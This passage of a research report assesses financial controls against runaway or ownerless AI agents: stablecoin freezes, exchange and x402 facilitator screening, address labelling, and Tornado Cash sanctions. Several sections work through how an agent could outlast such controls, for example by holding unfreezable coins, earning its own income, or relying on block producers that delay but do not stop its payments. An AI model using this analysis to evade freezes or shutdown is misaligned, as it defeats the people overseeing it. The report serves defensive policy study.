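*US authorities freeze billions in stolen Binance crypto* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the total had passed $2.7 billion by 12 November. Thompson reports that by late November the authorities had frozen, seized or recovered more than $2.9 billion, about 46% of what the hackers took. Most of that came from freezes in the first hour.

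Circle can evidently freeze money in well under an hour, but it is unclear whether it would act that fast in an ordinary case. In this one, Binance noticed the theft quickly, could identify the addresses and had the government's support. Somebody worried about an agent with a few thousand dollars would have much less influence.

### How much issuers have frozen

Tether told ICIJ that it had helped freeze about $4.7 billion linked to illicit activity. In January 2026, Tether made its largest single freeze up to that point, of $182 million in wallets connected to Venezuela's state oil company, according to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026). The security company BlockSec counted $1.26 billion of USDT frozen on Ethereum and Tron during 2025.

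Estimates of how much USDC Circle has frozen conflict. ICIJ cites the blockchain researcher Yury Serov, who found that at least 119 million USDC was frozen in mid-2026. *StableAML* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Griffin and others that put the total above $1 billion for USDC and above $4 billion for USDT. The higher USDC figure could include money that Circle later released, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. If Serov's figure is about right, Circle froze roughly nine times that amount after the Binance theft.

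The best academic count, in *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), covers only Ethereum. It found that Tether blacklisted 2,418 USDT addresses and Circle blacklisted 341 USDC addresses between November 2017 and August 2025, freezing more than $1.5 billion in total. In 2021, *CeFi vs. DeFi* had found 449 USDT addresses and 8 USDC addresses. Both issuers have become much more willing to freeze money, but Tether still does so far more often. Circle's less frequent freezing is a problem for controls on agents, because nearly all x402 spending is in USDC.

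### How much money gets away

A freeze can fail if the money leaves before the issuer acts or while it is acting. On Tron, one of Tether's signers proposes a freeze and another confirms it. The proposal is public, and BlockSec reports that the confirmation has sometimes taken up to 44 minutes. AMLBot, which sells anti-money-laundering tools, described the problem in *Tether Freeze Gap Becomes Laundering Loophole for Criminals* (2025). Holders moved more than $78 million during such gaps. PeckShield, a security company, confirmed the delay but told CoinGape that it was an operational issue and not necessarily a fault in the contract.

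Requiring two signatures prevents a single employee, or someone with one stolen key, from freezing anyone's money. The $78 million lost between signatures is less than 2% of the $4.7 billion that Tether says it has helped to freeze, though the two figures cover different periods. More money probably leaves before anyone contacts the issuer, or while the police wait for a court, than between the two signatures.

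Wu and colleagues found that at least 7.3% of blacklisted USDT addresses and 18.7% of blacklisted USDC addresses were already empty when the freeze took effect. These figures exclude freezes that the issuer later lifted and freezes meant to rescue tokens sent to the wrong place. The higher figure for USDC fits Circle's practice of waiting for a legal order, though it might also reflect differences in the kinds of addresses each company freezes. Both percentages understate how often funds were moved out before a freeze, because an address with one dollar left does not count as empty.

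BlockSec reports from its own USDT data that about 54% of blacklisted addresses had sent out at least 90% of the money they had ever received. A wallet in ordinary use would show the same pattern, although BlockSec's term for it, "pre-freeze exit", suggests that most of the money escaped the freeze. Suppose an agent received $20,000 over a year and spent $50 a day on compute. It would have spent $18,250, or 91%, and would have $1,750 left. A freeze at that point would catch everything the agent still had, but the wallet would count as a pre-freeze exit.

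No published figure gives the share of a target's balance that a freeze usually catches, measured from when someone first tried to stop the money, but individual cases give some idea. CryptoSlate's *Did Tether just freeze $72M in USDT* describes an address that received 120.2 million USDT and began sending it on before Tether froze about $72 million, or 60%. The owner and the source of the money were unknown, so this case may not be typical of thefts, and it is even less typical of agents.

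### What a freeze does to an agent's reserves

An agent that has $6,000 in stablecoins, earns nothing and spends $50 a day on compute can run for 120 days. The table shows how long it could continue after a freeze today.

| What the freeze catches | Money left | Days left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the money has already moved | $6,000 | 120 |
| 60% | $2,400 | 48 |
| 90% | $600 | 12 |
| Everything | $0 | 0, plus any compute already paid for |

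A single transaction that freezes 90% of the agent's money would leave it able to pay for 12 more days of compute instead of 120. The agent could still do harm in those 12 days, and if it had paid a month's rent in advance, it could keep its server until the month ended even with an empty wallet. The freeze would therefore work better alongside a request to the host to shut down the server.

Delay matters less with an agent than with a thief, who expects a freeze and moves the money at once. If an agent with $6,000 keeps it in one wallet and spends $50 a day, a freeze that takes a week still catches $5,650. If a court took three months, the agent would have spent $4,500, and the freeze would come only 30 days before the money ran out. Circle's policy would therefore work tolerably against an agent with a large balance if the order came within a week or two, but would be nearly useless against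 one with a small balance.

If the same agent earned $30 a day, its balance would fall by only $20 a day and last 300 days. Freezing 90% of the balance would cut that to 30 days, assuming the agent could receive later earnings at another address. An agent that earned $50 a day would lose its savings but could keep running as long as customers paid on time. Freezes therefore work best against agents that spend down a deposit, as most seem to do at present, and least well against those that earn enough to cover their costs.

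The $6,000 is also small compared with the sums that issuers usually freeze. Blacklisting an address is equally easy whatever its balance, but the investigation and legal work cost about as much for a small wallet as for a fairly large one. Police with many fraud victims waiting may reasonably give low priority to an AI agent that can pay its bills.

### Wrongful freezes and appeals

On 23 March 2026, nine days before the Drift theft, Circle froze 16 wallets in connection with a sealed civil case in the United States. BlockEden.xyz reports that Circle later released five of them after complaints from the crypto industry. Circle argues for waiting for legal process before freezing wallets. A court order makes somebody accountable for a freeze, but a judge who has heard only one side in a sealed case can still get the addresses wrong.

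Freezes can also affect innocent people. Daodu warns that an issuer may freeze the wallet of someone who unknowingly received stolen tokens in a private trade. *CeFi vs. DeFi* points out that the problem is larger when many users keep tokens in a shared pool controlled by a smart contract. If the issuer froze the pool's address, it would block everyone's tokens, including those of users with no connection to a crime.

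A holder who wants a freeze lifted has to persuade the issuer or whoever requested it. Circle requires formal confirmation that the legal obligation or security reason no longer applies, according to CryptoSlate, so the holder generally has to go back to the court or agency. Tether has more discretion, and the holder has to find out why it froze the tokens and then negotiate with it. Some customers told Weeks and Kharif that Tether charged a fee to return their tokens.

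Either these appeals seldom succeed or people seldom make them. EMM Legal reports that Tether has removed only 3.6% of the addresses it ever blacklisted. The low rate could mean that Tether chooses its targets carefully or that innocent holders give up, so it cannot be used to estimate how many freezes were mistakes. Delay is also a problem, because Tether destroyed more than half of the USDT it froze in 2025. A holder who wins an appeal after the tokens are destroyed needs Tether to issue new ones.

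If an issuer mistakenly froze the funds of a business that uses agents lawfully, the agents could stop running when their next bill came due, long before an appeal was decided. Holding stablecoins from more than one issuer would reduce this risk, but it would also make justified freezes less effective. An ownerless agent would have more trouble appealing, because it cannot go to court in its own name and anyone who appealed on its behalf would have to explain their connection to the money. As with identity checks, requiring a responsible person may do more than the technology to separate ownerless agents from ordinary customers.

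### Tokens that nobody can freeze

After the first freezes, the Binance hackers still held more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion. Neither coin has an issuer that could freeze it. Binance itself held bitcoin and ether, so the hackers may have stolen much of this money in that form. The holdings therefore don't prove that criminals respond to freezes by switching to other tokens, although people often cite them as proof.

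Ether can sometimes be frozen. Some networks built on top of Ethereum have a committee with emergency powers, and Daodu reports that Arbitrum's committee froze 8,425 of the stolen ether, worth about $19 million. Issuers of smaller stablecoins can usually freeze them too. Ripple froze about $40 million of its stablecoin after the Binance theft. Some stablecoins are backed by other crypto assets and have no central issuer, but they have a small share of the market.

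An agent that held bitcoin or ether would give up the stable prices that make USDC useful. If $6,000 in bitcoin lost a quarter of its value, the agent in the example would have 90 days left instead of 120. It would also need to convert some of its money whenever a supplier wanted stablecoins. Converting the whole balance at a 1% fee would cost $60, little more than a day of running time. That is too little to deter an agent that expects a freeze, so the main obstacle is finding suppliers that accept other coins or someone willing to make the exchange.

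Agents may now rely on USDC partly because hardly anyone has tried to freeze their money. If freezes became common, developers who wanted their agents to be hard to stop would have a reason to choose another cryptocurrency, while those who only wanted to pay bills would probably stay with USDC.

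## Checks at exchanges and payment processors

Nobody can freeze bitcoin that an agent holds, and an agent that earns and spends its coins directly may never need an exchange. But the host usually has to pay for electricity, rent and staff in ordinary money, so somebody has to convert the coins. The exchange or payment processor that does this can check where the coins came from and refuse them.

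### What a regulated exchange does

A regulated exchange first identifies its customer. CoinList, for example, asked applicants for their address and country of residence. It checked customers against sanctions lists, including one from the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). By spring 2021, its software was also meant to reject anyone with an address or identity card from a fully sanctioned territory. OFAC found that these procedures still missed some users, according to Baker McKenzie's *CoinList Pays $1.2 Million to Settle Potential Liability* (2023).

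Another exchange, Kraken, checked its customers against the lists every day and reviewed the internet addresses they had signed up from. Users who appeared to be in Iran still made transactions worth more than $1.68 million. The law firm Wilson Sonsini sees the resulting penalty as a sign that OFAC wants exchanges to monitor customers' locations for as long as they remain customers. A check at sign-up has a similar weakness with agents, because a person can pass it and later give the account to an agent, or lose control of an agent that already has access.

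The exchange also screens deposits. Its software looks up the address that sent the coins, and often the addresses that held them earlier, in a database of addresses linked to crime or sanctions. If it finds a match, the exchange may hold the coins and ask the customer to explain them.

An exchange that suspects a crime reports it confidentially to a government agency. The report stops nothing by itself, because an investigator still has to read it and decide to act. An agent's payments may also not fit the patterns that exchanges look for. Hodge points out that they are too small to reach nearly any size threshold but numerous enough to exceed nearly every threshold for number, so controls designed for people's payments work badly. Lowering the size threshold would catch more agents, but it would also flag a huge number of ordinary small payments.

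### The travel rule

The travel rule comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. It requires exchanges and financial institutions to obtain, keep and immediately pass on certain details about the sender and recipient of a transfer (FATF, 2026).

If Alice sends coins from her exchange account to Bob's account at another exchange, her exchange tells Bob's who she is. If an agent pays from a self-custodial wallet, no company at the sending end can supply a name, so the receiving exchange has only the address and whatever its own customer, probably the host, can tell it. FATF wants exchanges to monitor such transfers more closely and to check the riskier ones further.

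Exchange records are more useful for finding an agent's owner. Most active agent wallets seem to depend on a person's deposits. If the person sends the deposits from an exchange, the exchange has their name and a record of the wallet they funded. An investigator who knew the agent's wallet address could trace the owner even if the host had never checked anyone's identity.

Many countries have adopted the travel rule, but far fewer enforce it. Of the 109 jurisdictions that answered FATF's 2026 survey question, 91 (83%) had passed a law implementing it, up from 73% in 2025. Only 36 of the 91, or a third of all those that answered, had taken supervisory or enforcement action over it. FATF's summary describes the other 55 as "almost half" of those with a law, although by its own count they are 60%. FATF suggests that many of the laws are too new for much enforcement.

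The figure of 36 may be too high, because governments reported on themselves. On a related question, 95 of 130 jurisdictions said they required exchanges to register or hold a licence, but FATF's assessors found the requirement satisfactory in only 59 of 149. Some of those assessments may be out of date. A count of jurisdictions also gives a small country as much weight as one with several of the world's largest exchanges.

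Exchanges based abroad are another gap. Of 114 jurisdictions that have or plan licensing rules, only 39 reported extending them to some exchanges with no local presence. Some trading takes place through smart contracts. Four jurisdictions require such arrangements to register or hold a licence, and only two have licensed or registered any. But these contracts mostly swap one token for another, so a host that needs ordinary money still has to find a business that will pay it out.

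Businesses with weak checks can handle very large sums. FATF describes a financial group in Cambodia that laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, including $37 million from North Korean thefts. Both fraudsters and state hackers relied on the group, so action against it could affect both. This case shows that a host determined to convert a few thousand dollars of suspect coins might find a business willing to do it, although one case cannot establish what share of criminal money passes through such businesses.

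### How addresses get their labels, and how often they are wrong

Deposit screening depends on labels that connect addresses with their owners or with crimes. *BlockSci* (2017), which describes software for analysing blockchains, says that labelling an address requires dealing with the business behind it, and that nobody can automate this on a large scale. Companies such as Chainalysis and Elliptic specialise in the work. According to *Cryptocurrency Address Clustering and Labeling* (Wang, Ichijo and Xiao, 2020), the exchange Binance got its first labels mainly from public websites that collect information from their users, and from notes by its customers.

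Software then spreads each label to other addresses that seem to have the same owner. A single bitcoin payment can draw on several addresses, and because each one needs its own secret key, the same person probably controls them all. The payer may also receive change at a new address, which the software tries to identify. These assumptions are reasonable, but one mistaken link can cause the software to label a stranger's address as a criminal's.

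It is hard to measure how often this happens, because researchers seldom know who owns an address. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) identifies a lack of reliable data for testing how well software recognises change. *Exploring Unconfirmed Transactions for Effective Bitcoin Address Clustering* (2023) notes that a public set of labels that several studies treat as correct may contain errors, and that analysis companies do not disclose the information they rely on. *Heuristic-Based Address Clustering in Cardano Blockchain* (2025) reports that grouping Cardano addresses produced some "superclusters", and says that false links probably created them.

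Labels for well-documented crimes may be much more accurate. *Showing the Receipts* (2024) compared 1,013 addresses identified as receiving ransomware payments with data from a second analysis company. It found 8 suspected errors, or 0.8%. An address counted as suspect if most of its money went on to low-risk businesses, but real ransom money could also go there. The two companies may also have made some of the same mistakes, which the test would miss. The result is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of labels for other crimes, and an even poorer one for labels for agents.

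Agents also make it harder to group wallets by owner. Investigators often treat a shared source of money as strong evidence that wallets belong to one person. But Ling and colleagues point out that companies managing wallets for customers' agents commonly fund all the wallets from one account. Software that relied on this evidence could treat thousands of unrelated customers as a single owner. If one customer's agent then stole money, all of them might have their payments blocked.

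For a runaway agent, the more likely screening error is that its address has not been labeled. Privy's *x402 sanctions screening* warns developers that a blocklist does not catch newly created addresses or money that reached the payer indirectly. Screening companies can trace some indirect transfers, but an address with a clean history will pass until somebody reports it. An owner who has lost control of an agent is well placed to report the address, which they may know even without having the wallet's key.

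### Why the check falls mainly on the host

A host that accepts crypto can turn it into ordinary money through a payment processor or an exchange. A processor can see the agent's address and refuse the payment before the host provides a server. If the host collects the coins itself and later sells them on an exchange, the exchange's customer is the host, and the agent's payment may arrive mixed with hundreds of others, weeks after the agent used the server.

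The exchange can still influence the host. If it holds the host's deposit because some of the coins came from a labelled address, the host has a good reason to drop the customer who sent them. An agent that spends $50 a day brings in about $1,500 a month, and few hosts would risk losing their exchange account for that.

The pressure an exchange can put on a host depends on how much crypto the host has to sell. Suppose a host earns $100,000 a month, $20,000 of it in crypto, and has bills of $85,000. The $80,000 in ordinary money covers most of the bills, so the host needs to convert only $5,000 of its crypto. If all its customers paid in crypto, it would have to convert $85,000. A host that specialises in crypto customers is therefore much more vulnerable to an exchange's refusal than one with only a few.

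The check works least well on someone who rents out a home computer. The owner may have only an electricity bill to pay, and may be happy to keep the coins as savings. A company that resells inference is less able to avoid the check because it has to keep paying the model company.

### What x402 facilitators screen for

In x402, the facilitator can do some of what a payment processor does. According to Coinbase's *CDP Facilitator*, the exchange's service checks addresses before sending a payment to the blockchain and declines payments that involve sanctioned or "high-risk" ones. The documentation does not mention checking who owns the paying agent or what it is buying.

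Coinbase has more information about the seller, who needs an account and an API key to use the service. It could therefore threaten to cut off a seller who kept serving a dangerous agent.

A payment facilitator that charges as little as Coinbase could not afford thorough checks on buyers and can realistically offer only automatic screening. Coinbase charges a tenth of a cent per transaction after the first thousand each month, so it would need the fees from 39,000 such transactions to pay for one identity check at $39, the Commerce Department's estimate for a host.

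A refusal by the largest facilitator would affect a large part of the market. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) covers 15 facilitators that handled 99% of observed x402 transactions. Coinbase handled 77.17 million transactions worth $26.85 million, about half of the 15 facilitators' transactions and nearly two-thirds of their value. Only 6.77% of 53,576 servers used more than one facilitator. If Coinbase declined an agent's payment, most sellers using Coinbase would have no other facilitator set up to process it.

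They could find one, though. Coinbase's *FAQ* describes the protocol as "permissionless", meaning that anyone can run a facilitator, and sellers can also settle payments themselves. Ling and colleagues identified 30 facilitators on Base by combining two unofficial lists, because there is no authoritative registry. A regulator that wanted every facilitator to block an address would have trouble finding them all.

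### What the law requires

American law generally treats a business that accepts and transmits other people's money as a money transmitter. Money transmitters must register with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, and have controls against money laundering. According to Mondaq's *Activating HTTP 402*, FinCEN has long applied this test to exchanges and to companies that hold customers' wallets. A processor that takes crypto from an agent and pays dollars to a host probably meets it too. The host probably doesn't. AMLBot's *US Crypto Regulations 2026* explains that using crypto on its own behalf does not by itself make a business a money transmitter.

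It is less clear whether the rules cover x402 facilitators. Cloudflare notes that a facilitator never holds the money it helps to move. Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues explain in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* that licensing depends on whether a company receives money or has meaningful control over its movement. Software that simply carries out payments its users have authorised is more likely to fall outside the rules. A platform that holds wallet keys or can pause and redirect payments may need a licence, even if it has those powers only to prevent fraud. Regulators have not yet settled how the rules apply to agents.

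The uncertainty gives companies that want to avoid licensing a reason to give up the powers that would let them stop a runaway agent. A facilitator may be able to avoid this problem, since declining to submit a payment is a weaker form of control than holding the money. The buyer keeps the coins and can try another facilitator.

Sanctions law is stricter. In the United States and Britain, a company can be liable even for unknowingly breaching sanctions, according to WalletConnect's *Stablecoin sanctions screening with confidence*. A facilitator therefore has good reason to screen for sanctioned addresses whether or not it is a money transmitter. But an agent that has merely lost its owner is not on any sanctions list. The table summarises what each company is likely to check and what American law requires of it.

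| Company | What it can check | Duties under American law |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Customer's identity and source of coins | Money-laundering controls and sanctions |
| Processor that pays hosts in dollars | Host's identity and the agent's address | Probably the same as an exchange |
| x402 facilitator | Addresses of buyer and seller | Sanctions; money-transmitter status unsettled |
| Host paid in crypto | Its own customer records | Sanctions, but generally no money-transmitter duties |

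None of these companies has a general duty to find out whether a customer is an agent. A processor or facilitator that refused an agent because nobody controlled it would mostly be applying its own policy.

### What happened when banks dropped spammers' shops

The idea that cutting off a seller's payments can stop its business has been tested fairly well. Around 2010, criminals used spam to advertise websites selling counterfeit software and drugs. Customers almost always paid by card, so the sellers needed banks that would accept card payments for them.

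*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) builds on a 2011 study by several of the same researchers. In that study, they bought goods from shops advertised in spam and worked with their card issuer to find out which bank received each payment. Three banks handled payments for the sites advertised in more than 95% of the spam they studied. A seller could replace a blocked web address in minutes for a few dollars, but finding a new bank could take weeks.

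The 2012 study covered 40 sales organisations, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling software. Over about two years, the researchers made 429 successful purchases, which went through 30 banks. Meanwhile, companies whose products the sellers were copying had begun making test purchases and complaining to the card networks. The network traced the payment to a bank and told the bank to deal with the seller or risk a fine. The researchers obtained records of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the seller's account disappeared within 30 days.

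The next table shows what happened when the researchers tried to buy from an organisation again after one of its accounts had gone out of use.

| Result of the next purchase | Account with no known complaint (185) | Account with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Same bank took the payment | 36% | 10% |
| Different bank took the payment | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

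Complaints were clearly associated with a change of bank, but they made much less difference to whether the organisation could take payments at all. After an account with complaints was lost, no further purchase succeeded in 21% of cases, compared with 18% for accounts without complaints. The difference was large for software sellers, at 6 of 16 accounts with complaints and 8 of 44 without. For drug sellers, the share was lower with complaints (4 of 32) than without (26 of 141). These numbers are small, and some sellers may have refused an order because they suspected a test purchase.

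McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to the persistence of one large software company, which complained about all the organisations selling counterfeit software and pursued each new account they opened. Banks that specialised in risky customers then had little reason to accept them. One organisation, OEMPay, announced in late November 2011 that it was closing while it looked for a new way to take payments, and a member of a Russian-language forum wrote that all the programmes selling software had shut down. Complaints against drug sellers were less comprehensive, and the drug business was larger and more profitable.

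Even a seller that found another bank lost money. Banks commonly held 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days in case customers demanded refunds. A seller whose account closed could lose all the held money, in many cases more than $1 million. Some sellers tried to keep investigators out by demanding more documents from customers, but this drove away real buyers too. A marketer reported that only about a tenth of orders went through at one drug seller after it began asking for photo ID. By 2016, rogue payment companies were sharing lists of buyers they suspected of making test purchases, according to McCoy (2016).

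### How agents' suppliers differ from spammers' shops

Most hosts should be easier to persuade than the spammers were. A counterfeit-drug seller's business depended on its illegal sales, but an ordinary host can drop one agent and keep its other customers. Investigators could also copy the test purchases by renting a cheap server with crypto. This could reveal which payment processor the host uses, and the processor could then start screening for a runaway agent's address.

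However, a facilitator is much easier to replace than a bank. A seller may only need to change its software settings, and the facilitator can't withhold the seller's revenue because it never holds the money. Visa could also fine banks that kept serving counterfeiters, and ultimately stop them from offering card services. No organisation has that power over x402 facilitators. Circle comes closest, because nearly all x402 payments use its stablecoin, but its main power is to freeze addresses.

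Some spammers tried to replace card payments with other methods, including PayPal and Bitcoin. By all accounts this failed, probably because their customers were used to paying by card. An agent doesn't have this problem, since it and its host already use crypto. The spam results therefore apply mostly when the host converts its coins into ordinary money, and hardly at all when the agent pays the host.

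A payment company under pressure might find it simplest to stop serving hosts that accept crypto. The host in the earlier example could then lose up to $20,000 a month in lawful business because of one agent that paid it $1,500. Refusing only payments from the agent's address would avoid nearly all of that harm, if the address were labeled correctly.

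## What sanctions on mixers achieved

Exchanges and payment processors screen coins by tracing where they came from, and mixers are designed to hide that history. In August 2022, the United States sanctioned the mixer Tornado Cash. This is also the closest precedent for acting against an agent without an owner, because Tornado Cash was software that handled money and that nobody could switch off. Its use fell by about 70% after the sanctions, but the software kept working, and an appeals court later ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers.

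### Mixers with and without an operator

A company-run mixer combines coins from many customers and pays each customer back, minus a fee, in coins that came from other people. Anyone reading the public ledger can see money going in and coming out but can't easily match the two. The operator holds all the coins until it pays them out, and may keep records of who sent what. Police who find the operator's servers can stop the service, seize the coins and perhaps read the records.

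Tornado Cash does the same job with smart contracts on Ethereum, as Willett explained in the appeals court's opinion in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 100 ether, into a pool of identical deposits and keeps a secret code. Whoever has the code can later withdraw 100 ether to a different address. The withdrawal includes a mathematical proof that this person knows the code for one of the deposits, without revealing which one. Privacy depends on other people using the pool. If 1,000 people have each made one deposit, an observer has a one in a thousand chance of guessing the right depositor.

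The developers uploaded the contracts in 2019 and could change them at first. In 2020 they gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, after which nobody could alter or remove the pools. Holders of the project's token, TORN, can vote on some optional features but have no control over the pools.

### What each company did in August 2022

On 8 August 2022, the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, put Tornado Cash's website and 37 of its smart contracts on the sanctions list, which barred Americans from dealing with them. OFAC alleged that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the mixer. This included at least $455 million stolen for North Korea, according to Ledger Insights. But the $7 billion appears to be nearly all the money that had passed through Tornado Cash, and the analysis company Elliptic traced about $1.5 billion of it to crime.

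Most of the companies around the contracts reacted within days.

| Layer | Response |
|---|---|
| Project website | Went offline |
| GitHub, which hosted the source code | Removed the code and suspended developers' accounts, then restored a read-only copy in September |
| Infura and Alchemy, which connect many wallets to Ethereum | Blocked requests to the listed contracts |
| Circle | Froze about 75,000 USDC at listed addresses |
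| Exchanges | Some blocked transactions involving listed addresses |
| Companies that assemble Ethereum's blocks | Some left the mixer's transactions out |
| The roughly 7,500 computers that check and store the ledger | Continued to accept blocks containing the mixer's transactions |

The pools kept running. Circle's freeze affected only the USDC pools, and most of the mixer's money was in ether. Users with enough technical skill could still deposit and withdraw without the website.

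### How far use fell

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff study, compares the mixer's ether pools on Ethereum before and after the sanctions, using transactions from January 2020 to December 2023.

| Weekly average | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
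| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New addresses receiving withdrawals | 439 | 163 | −63% |

The value of TORN also fell by 60% within days of the sanctions. It had been rising until the day before them, so the market doesn't seem to have expected them.

The sanctions are by far the most likely cause of the drop, which was sudden and came in the week of the announcement. Still, a before-and-after comparison can't show what would have happened without them, and crypto markets were also falling in 2022. Which part of the response mattered most is less clear. Some users may have feared prosecution, while others may have been unable to use the mixer without its website.

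Although fewer people used the mixer, the three smaller pools recovered from an initial rush of withdrawals, and their average balances were higher after the sanctions than before. This comparison slightly overstates the growth, because the earlier average includes the mixer's first months, when the pools were nearly empty. The average balance of the largest pool, which takes deposits of 100 ether, fell by about 4,300 ether. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that Tornado Cash still worked as a privacy tool, but with fewer and less varied users to hide among.

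*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) followed the mixer on Ethereum and two other blockchains until June 2025. It reports that activity fell by more than 90% on all three within a month, and that the Ethereum pools lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months and kept shrinking.

Their own transaction counts don't fit this account of Ethereum. They report an average of more than 3,800 deposits a week before the sanctions, which would total over 500,000. Yet they count only 201,751 deposits through June 2025, so the weekly figure is probably a peak. Subtracting withdrawals from deposits also leaves about 148,000 ether in the pools in June 2025, roughly a quarter below the 200,000 they report before the sanctions. The New York Fed's figures are therefore the better guide to Ethereum.

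The study is more useful on the other two blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon. Use of Tornado Cash collapsed there too, although both have weaker ties to American companies. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest this happened because the main wallets use the same compliance software on every chain. They saw no real rebound after the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, but their data end only three months later. They also could not tell how many users had moved to other ways of hiding payments, so the fall in use of Tornado Cash may overstate the fall in mixing.

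### Why refusals by block producers caused only delays

Ethereum adds a block of transactions to its ledger every 12 seconds. Specialist companies called builders assemble most blocks, and intermediaries called relays pass them to a proposer, whom the network picks at random to add the next block. A builder can leave a transaction out, a relay can reject a block that contains it, and a proposer can choose to use only relays that reject such blocks. But the transaction then waits for the next block, which may come from somebody else who is willing to include it.

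If a share *c* of blocks excludes a transaction, and each block is independent of the last, the transaction waits for 1/(1 − *c*) blocks on average.

| Share of blocks that exclude the transaction | Average wait |
|---|---|
| None | 12 seconds |
| 46% | 22 seconds |
| 80% | 1 minute |
| 89% | 1 minute 49 seconds |
| 99% | 20 minutes |

Wahrstätter and colleagues, whose 2023 paper the New York Fed study builds on, measured the actual delays. They found that companies trying to comply with the sanctions made 46% of blocks, and that the average wait for the mixer's transactions rose by 85%, from about 16 seconds to 29. The formula also gives an increase of 85% for that share. The match is partly luck, since individual delays varied a great deal, but it supports the idea that refusals delayed transactions without stopping them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, had estimated in August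 2022 that refusals by 80% of validators would cause a delay of about a minute, according to Blockworks' *Is Ethereum Censorship a Concern Post-Merge?*

Companies that promised to exclude sanctioned transactions did not exclude all of them. At first, relays that said they complied with the sanctions supplied more than 80% of relayed blocks. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that every one of these relays let some sanctioned transactions through. When OFAC added addresses to its list on 8 November 2022, none of them adapted promptly. *SoK* (2022) found that one was still passing on transactions involving a newly listed address three weeks later.

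Brownworth and colleagues found that the share of blocks containing the mixer's transactions generally rose between September 2022 and December 2023, and they saw no sign of network-wide exclusion. But this share is a poor measure of block producers' willingness to include these transactions. Ethereum adds about 50,400 blocks a week, so about 650 deposits and withdrawals a week could appear in at most 1.3% of blocks, even if every builder accepted them. A rise in the share could mean that more people were using the mixer.

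Data on individual builders are more informative. Towards the end of August 2023, builders responsible for 89% of blocks stopped including the mixer's transactions. One builder then handled nearly all the mixer transactions that the 12 largest builders processed. Brownworth and colleagues attribute the change to a court decision of 17 August that upheld the sanctions. But prosecutors announced criminal charges against two of the mixer's developers on 23 August, and weekly data can't separate the effects of the two events. Either way, companies that had accepted these transactions for a year stopped once the legal risk became clearer.

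Proposers did not change their behavior. Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025) reports that the two largest, with about 40% of blocks between them, accepted blocks containing the mixer's transactions throughout, while some others never did. Money doesn't seem to have been the reason, because those blocks carried fees 15% to 23% lower than others. The article concludes that the large proposers valued resistance to censorship. Some proposers may also have accepted whatever their software selected without thinking about it.

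Block production has since become more concentrated. Two builders assembled more than 80% of blocks in 2024 and 2025, according to *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026). This makes it easier for a government to identify the main builders, but if both refused a transaction, it would still go through in a minute or so. Even a 20-minute delay would not matter to an agent that pays its host once a month, so refusals are almost useless against it unless nearly all block producers refuse.

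### Ordinary users and criminals

None of these studies separates criminals from other users, because the mixer hides who they are. Deposit size is the nearest substitute. Weekly deposits fell in every pool, but the balances of the small pools recovered, which Brownworth and colleagues see as a possible sign that ordinary users came back. Large depositors were slower to return. They could have been thieves who had found another mixer, or investment firms whose lawyers had told them to stay away.

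Individual thefts provide better evidence about North Korea. United Nations sanctions monitors reported that North Korean hackers laundered $147.5 million through Tornado Cash in March 2024, 19 months after the United States sanctioned it. State hackers have little reason to fear an American fine, so the sanctions may well have deterred lawful users more than the users they targeted.

The loss of lawful users still made laundering harder. At ether's price at the time, $147.5 million would have taken roughly 400 deposits of 100 ether, and the ether pools together had averaged about 300 deposits a week since the sanctions. The hackers would therefore have made a large share of the deposits they were trying to hide among, which helps investigators match deposits with withdrawals.

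### Mixers that police could shut down

The Treasury sanctioned its first mixer, Blender, in May 2022, after Blender had processed about $20.5 million from a theft by North Korean hackers. Blender was already closing. In October a mixer called Sinbad appeared, and Elliptic found strong signs that the same people ran it. North Korean hackers also used Sinbad. The Treasury sanctioned Sinbad in November 2023, and this time American, Dutch and Finnish authorities also seized the mixer's website. In January 2025, American prosecutors charged three Russians with operating both mixers.

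Blender's operators apparently replaced it within about five months, and the replacement lasted a little over a year. The sanctions named only Blender, so a new name was enough to attract customers again, at least until investigators connected the two services.

In March 2023, German and American authorities seized the servers of another mixer, ChipMixer, along with about €44 million in bitcoin. Prosecutors charged a man in Vietnam with running it and alleged that it had processed more than $3 billion since 2017. Swiss and German police shut down Cryptomixer in November 2025, taking three servers and more than €25 million in bitcoin. Cryptomixer had been running since 2016, so a mixer can stay open for years even when it has an operator.

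Courts can also imprison operators. Roman Sterlingov, who ran the mixer Bitcoin Fog, was sentenced to twelve and a half years in 2024, and a federal appeals court has since upheld his conviction, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. The court accepted that the blockchain tracing linking him to the service was sufficiently reliable.

Closing company-run mixers may have pushed some criminals back to Tornado Cash, which nobody could close. North Korean hackers returned to it in March 2024, and Elliptic suggested that they had few large alternatives left after Sinbad closed.

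### The court ruling and the delisting

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury in September 2022. The sanctions rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president respond to foreign threats by blocking property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Treasury therefore needed to identify property in which a foreign person or organisation had an interest.

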